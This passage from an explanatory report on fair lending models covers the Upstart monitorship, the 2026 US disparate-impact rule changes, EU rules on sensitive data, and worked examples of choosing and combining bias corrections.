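The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its lending model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore asked the company to apply the same method to its current model and to later updates.

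Black and colleagues blame the delay on a slow search through one kind of change, and suggest that tools for locating the source of bias might have led to a better model sooner. That is plausible, but according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), safeguards for Upstart's confidential data also made the testing much slower than an internal review would have been.

Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations but rejected the 10-point standard, saying that the monitor's approach would unacceptably reduce its models' accuracy.

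To illustrate how the monitor's method differed from Upstart's, suppose the existing model's error in five samples is 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 points, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher in every sample. The existing model's average error is 110, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative passes under the monitor's method because the 5-point difference is smaller than the standard error. It fails under Upstart's method, which compares the models sample by sample, because its error is higher every time.

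Upstart's method is better at detecting which model is more accurate. But a real difference can be too small to matter. The monitor tested this with an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to train it. On loans from the following quarter it was only 0.4 points worse. (The monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs, which may have helped it.)

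The monitor's standard also has a weakness, because its limit depends on how many samples the lender tests. With 15 samples instead of five, the limit would have fallen from 10 points to about 5, although Upstart's business needs would have been the same. A maximum loss of profit, agreed before the search, would reflect those needs more directly. But if the alternative has to perform just as well as the existing model, the search will rarely change anything, because engineers have already tuned the existing model for performance.

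Upstart later said it had developed a search based on adversarial training. It planned to use this method when a group's ratio fell below 0.80, and in some cases when the model overestimated a group's risk of default. The monitor did not check the results, but recommended that Upstart use the method, if it worked, whenever the ratio was below 0.90. So the monitor had no objection in principle to this kind of group-aware training.

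The company also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which gives disadvantaged groups better access to credit. It would have offered lower rates based on where applicants lived. The monitor and the two advocacy organisations declined to endorse the plan but did not judge its merits. At the time, federal rules allowed such programmes to select people by race or sex.

### US law in late 2026

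Federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to KPMG (2026), new credit rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implement this order and two others.

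The CFPB issued the main rule on April 22, 2026. Its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The CFPB argues that when the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, the phrase doesn't refer to the effects of a lender's actions. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency had never taken this position before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme.

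Since the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, this regulation no longer requires a lender offering personal loans to search for less discriminatory models. The rule keeps the ban on disparate treatment, so setting different thresholds for different groups is as risky as before.

The change may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations, including BLDS, the statistics firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship, sued in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. It expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and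 Discouragement Standards* (2026) treats the outcome as less certain.

Other federal laws still allow disparate impact claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act does, so a mortgage lender can face a claim that a lender making personal loans might not. For employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act itself. An executive order can change how agencies enforce that law, but it can't stop rejected applicants from suing.

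States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using their college's average loan default rate, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects, or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. A national lender or employer therefore still has good reason to look for less discriminatory models.

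### Sensitive data in the European Union

A European firm may not even be allowed to hold the data it needs to measure a gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of especially sensitive categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among these categories, so a bank can usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

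Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates an exception for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals and software that screens job applicants. The provider may use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other organisations, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

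This exception permits testing and correction, but it does not allow a bank to base decisions about applicants on their ethnic origin. EU discrimination law still applies to whatever correction the bank chooses.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), this law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

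The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would also have let more firms use sensitive data to correct bias, by covering systems that are not high-risk and companies that use a system somebody else built. A shop that wants to test its coupon model by ethnic origin should check the amended Act for the exact conditions before it collects any data.

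## How a manager can choose and combine corrections

A firm may be unable to make a correction even where the law allows it. A lender that builds its own model can act at all four control points, but one that buys a credit score can't change what the vendor predicts, which records the vendor uses or how it fits the model.

### What a firm controls when it buys a model

| Control point | Own model | Purchased score | Pretrained language model |
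|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Choose the outcome | Choose which decisions the score will inform | Choose the task |
| Data collection | Choose the records and inputs | Collect other data to use beside the score | Choose what to include in each request |
| Algorithm modification | Change any part of the training | Train a second model that uses the score as one input | Train it further, if the provider allows this |
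| Post-processing | Set the threshold | Set the threshold | Decide how staff or software will use the answers |

A lender can test a purchased score for bias without knowing how it is calculated. Suppose that among past borrowers who scored 620, 86% of group A and 92% of group B repaid. The score then understates how reliable group B's borrowers are compared with group A's, and the lender can look for an input, such as rent payments, that explains the difference.

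With a language model, the choice of task matters most. A lender that asks for a creditworthiness rating leaves the definition of creditworthiness to the model. If the lender asks the model only to copy income and rent from an applicant's documents into a table, staff can check the figures and the lender can use them in its own model.

Black, Bogen and colleagues point out in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) that US fair lending law covers lenders but not the vendors of credit scores. A lender that buys a score may therefore have to answer for a disparity that only the vendor can fix at its source. The lender has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should ask then which outcome the score predicts, how well it works for each group and how much notice the vendor gives of changes.

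### What practitioners do

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection, rather than model development, as the most important place to intervene. Many published methods require knowing which group each person belongs to, but the teams had only coarser information, so interviewees often struggled to apply them.

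Researchers have paid by far the most attention to a different stage, statistical modelling, mainly by proposing new corrections. Black and colleagues found this when they screened about 1,000 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and identified about 300 that dealt with bias from a specific stage of a project. Only 17% of the 300 offered a way to measure whether a particular choice would lead to unfairness. A manager will therefore find many algorithms but few tests for choosing between them.

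Fairness software has the same emphasis. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, found 62 fairness tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Half could both detect and reduce bias, mostly during training. Developers were still maintaining only 32% of all the tools.

Documentation is another obstacle. *BiMi Sheets* examined 20 methods from well-known toolkits. For more than half, the documentation didn't make clear whether the method could handle anything more complicated than a comparison of two groups. The paper also cites a user study by Deng and colleagues (2022), which found that practitioners would be more likely to adopt fairness tools if they had more help relating the tools' functions and results to their own situation. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) also complained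 that they lacked usable tools and found definitions of fairness hard to interpret and apply.

Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) recommended reviewing projects for bias early in the design and bringing in people from other disciplines. Interviews like these may make current practice look better than it is. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) warns that its volunteers may care more about fairness than most practitioners do, and may overstate what they do about it.

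American lenders have more formal procedures. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and everyone who worked for a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. Many lenders first rate each model by risk, and models that directly affect customers get the most testing. Staff often sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Red inputs are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear connection to credit. Models that approve or price loans also go through a disparate impact review, though the methods vary widely between firms.

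Lenders do all this work mainly because regulators can inspect them without waiting for a complaint. The researchers finished their interviews before the CFPB's 2026 rule, so some lenders may now do less of it. A firm in another industry could still copy the risk ratings and use them to give the most testing to the models that can do the most harm.

### How the four points compare in practice

The table gives rough estimates for a lender that builds its own model.

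| Control point | Time to take effect | Main skills | Can the lender reverse it? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Weeks if the lender already records a better outcome, otherwise months or years | Knowledge of the business and the people affected | With difficulty, once other systems and staff targets depend on it | Whether the outcome makes sense |
| Data collection | Months or years | Sampling, fieldwork and privacy | It can stop, but can't recover the money | Whether the records match the population |
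| Algorithm modification | Days or weeks, plus testing | Machine learning | Easily, if it has kept the old model | Results for each group; checking the method takes expertise |
| Post-processing | Hours or days, plus legal review | Statistics and law | Very easily | The thresholds and the results for each group |

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, some corrections are easier to audit than others. If a firm says it has corrected sampling bias by collecting new data, a regulator can check whether the data are now representative. Checking a mathematical correction may require specialised knowledge and new ways of auditing.

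Because the most fundamental corrections are often the slowest, the lender should start them first and use a faster one while it waits. But even a correction that is easy to reverse can do lasting damage. The lender can restore an old threshold in an afternoon, but this won't repair the credit records of people who defaulted while the new one was in place.

Suppose an American lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. The next four cases start from this ratio. The lender can't judge every correction by whether the ratio reaches 0.8. In the original example, 66.7% of A and 50% of B would repay, so even a perfect model would have a ratio of only 0.75.

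### If group B's error falls as records are added

Suppose the model's error rate for B is 38% when the lender trains it on 100 of B's records and 28% when it uses all 400. A's error has levelled off at 18%. The curve that fits B's results is

error(n) = 0.18 + 2/√n,

which predicts an error of 23% with 1,600 records and 20.5% with 6,400. The first 1,200 new records would cut the error by five points, and the next 4,800 by only 2.5.

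The first correction is therefore to collect about 1,200 more records and reassess. The lender could buy the records or generate them by making experimental loans. In the meantime, it can reweight its existing records if the resulting model beats an uncorrected one in repeated tests. An equalized odds constraint would be a poor choice with so few records, since it did badly on small datasets in tests by Akpinar and colleagues.

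The correction has worked if B's error falls to about 23% and the model approves more of the applicants from B who would repay. If the error is still 27%, more records of the same kind probably won't help, and the lender should spend the rest of its budget on new inputs.

Before buying anything, the lender should recheck a sample of recorded defaults. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) show what can happen without such a check in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*. They took US census data in which far more men than women had high incomes, and created a second outcome by changing some women's results from bad to good until both sexes had the same share of good outcomes. This outcome stood for what a firm might want to know, such as what people deserve for their skills.

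The researchers trained a model on the original outcomes and added up to 200 records, chosen partly to make the model fairer. The gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the original outcomes but grew when measured against the second outcome. Women also seemed better served when judged by the original outcomes, so a rule of collecting more data on whichever group seemed worse off would have meant collecting more on men.

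The same thing happened with 1,471 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, the researchers deliberately used the label from the person most biased against African American English. These are harsh tests, but rechecking 100 defaults costs much less than buying 1,200 records.

### If recorded defaults reflect unequal collection practices

Suppose the lender counts a payment that is 90 days late as a default. Its collectors phone late payers in group A after 45 days but don't phone those in group B until day 90. In each group, 20% of borrowers fall 30 days behind. Of those, 40% in A and 70% in B go on to default, so the recorded default rates are 8% and 14%.

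The lender should start by phoning everyone after 45 days and predicting whether a borrower will fall 30 days behind, which happens before any collector gets involved. It already has the records to train this model. Until it trusts the new model, it can run the old one alongside it and have staff review applicants for whom the two models give different results. It shouldn't add an equal opportunity constraint, because that would treat the old default records as correct.

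The lender can check its diagnosis within a few months. If unequal phone calls caused the gap, the share of B's late payers who go on to default should fall from 70% to about 40%. If it stays near 65% even when both groups get the same calls at the same time, people in B probably find it harder to catch up, perhaps because they have less savings. The old records would then have been mostly accurate, and the lender should go back to predicting defaults and decide whether to accept a lower profit to lend more to B.

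### If income predicts repayment differently in each group

Suppose the lender needs a 65% chance of repayment to break even, and finds this pattern:

| | Group A repays | Group B repays |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% | 70% |
| Low income | 55% | 60% |

A shared model based on income approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else, even though income reveals much less about people in group B. Adding group membership would let the model use income differently for each group, but an American lender can't safely do this. The lender therefore needs to find out why income is less informative for group B.

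One possible reason is that annual income doesn't show whether someone is paid steadily. Suppose repayment depends on income and steady pay in the same way in both groups.

| | Steady pay | Irregular pay |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90% repay | 50% repay |
| Low income | 70% repay | 40% repay |

If 87.5% of A's high earners have steady pay but only half of B's do, their repayment rates will be 85% for A and 70% for B, as in the first table. If half of A's low earners and two-thirds of B's have steady pay, their rates will be 55% for A and 60% for B.

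The first correction is to ask every applicant for recent payslips and add steadiness of pay to the model. The model would then approve people with steady pay at either income level. It would also refuse high earners with irregular pay, so some people in B would be worse off. While the lender collects enough payslips to refit the model, staff can request them from everyone near the current threshold and review those applications by hand.

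The correction has worked if people in A and B with the same new score repay at the same rate. If a test model that also uses group membership still predicts B's repayment much better than the new score does, some other input is missing. If the test model was no better even before the lender added payslips, the diagnosis was probably wrong. Separate models did little to narrow the accuracy gap in American mortgage lending, so a lender should run this test before paying for a new input.

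### If the data cannot change before a deadline

Suppose the contract for the lender's old system ends in six weeks. The deadline limits what the lender can change, but the lender still has to look for the source of the gap.

The first correction is to train many models on the existing data, including uncorrected and reweighted ones, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those about equally profitable. A firm whose industry allows separate thresholds could use them instead. The lender should set an expiry date for this correction, perhaps six months after launch.

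As an interim measure, the company can have a person review borderline applicants instead of letting the model refuse them automatically. If the new model still approves 60% of A's 600 applicants and 40% of B's 400, it refuses 240 from each group. Reviewing all 480 refusals at 20 minutes each would take 160 hours, or about four weeks for one person. Reviewing only the 120 closest to the threshold would take one week.

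If staff approve 15 of these people in A and 35 in B, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.78. If they approve 35 in A and 15 in B, it falls slightly, to 0.66. So the lender has to check the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations, and later compare repayment among the people staff approved.

Two findings should change the plan. If a quick recheck of 100 defaults in each group finds many more errors in group B, the lender can't trust comparisons based on those records and should correct the outcome data first. If none of the models narrows the gap by more than chance would explain, the lender should consider extending the old contract, provided the old system treats group B no worse.

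### Applying several corrections at once

In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine corrections alone and in 50 combinations of two or three. They used logistic regression on four datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, and repeated each test on three random splits of the data.

On average, two corrections made the models fairer than one, but a single correction did better in 44% of comparisons. Adding a third was as likely to make fairness worse as better, and it reduced predictive performance in 75% of comparisons.

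The choice of corrections mattered more than their number. The combination that most often ranked among the ten best altered the data, trained the model under a fairness constraint and finished with reject-option classification. Replacing only the last step with equalized odds post-processing produced the combination that most often ranked among the ten worst.

Average gaps also hid harm to both groups. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. Using three corrections instead of none lowered the score from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged group. On the income data, 13 of the corrections and combinations narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but 10 of those 13 raised the rate for at least one group.

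Ghai and colleagues used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might give better results. They also took the recorded outcomes as given and added no new records. Their results therefore apply to combining mathematical corrections on the same data, and are of little help in predicting what happens when a new target is combined with better data. Black and colleagues found few studies of how corrections at different stages affect one another.

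One correction can undo another when the two have different goals. Suppose the lender first trains a model that approves 50% of each group, then adjusts the outputs so that it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Since 66.7% of A and 50% of B would repay, the lender now approves 60% of A and 50% of B. It has paid for both corrections, but the approval rates are no longer equal.

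An old correction can also introduce bias if it stays in place after the problem is fixed. As in the earlier example, a lender might have given each of B's 400 records a weight of 1.5 to match A's 600. If it later collects 200 more records from B and keeps the weight, B will count as 900 people and A as 600. The lender should therefore work in order from the target to the data, the model and the threshold. Whenever it changes something earlier in that order, it should recalculate the later corrections.

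Some combinations work well because each correction does something the other can't. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of clinical trials that enrolled mostly white patients. New trials should represent people of all races, but nobody can repeat every old trial, so researchers also need to adjust the old results for who took part.

For example, suppose an old trial had 900 white and 100 Black patients, and a hospital's patients are 70% white and 30% Black. Giving each Black patient a weight of 3 and each white patient a weight of 0.78 makes the trial's racial mix match the hospital's. But the estimate for Black patients still comes from only 100 people. If half of them received the treatment, and about half of both the treated and untreated patients recovered, the standard error of the treatment's effect is 10 percentage points. Adding a new trial with 400 more Black patients would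 reduce it to 4.5 points. The hospital can use the weights immediately and recalculate them when the new results arrive.

A lender can find out whether a second correction adds anything by training four versions of its model: one with neither correction, one with each alone and one with both. Suppose the gap in true positive rates is ten points with neither, five with the first, six with the second and five with both. If repeated tests with different random seeds give the same pattern, the lender can drop the second correction.
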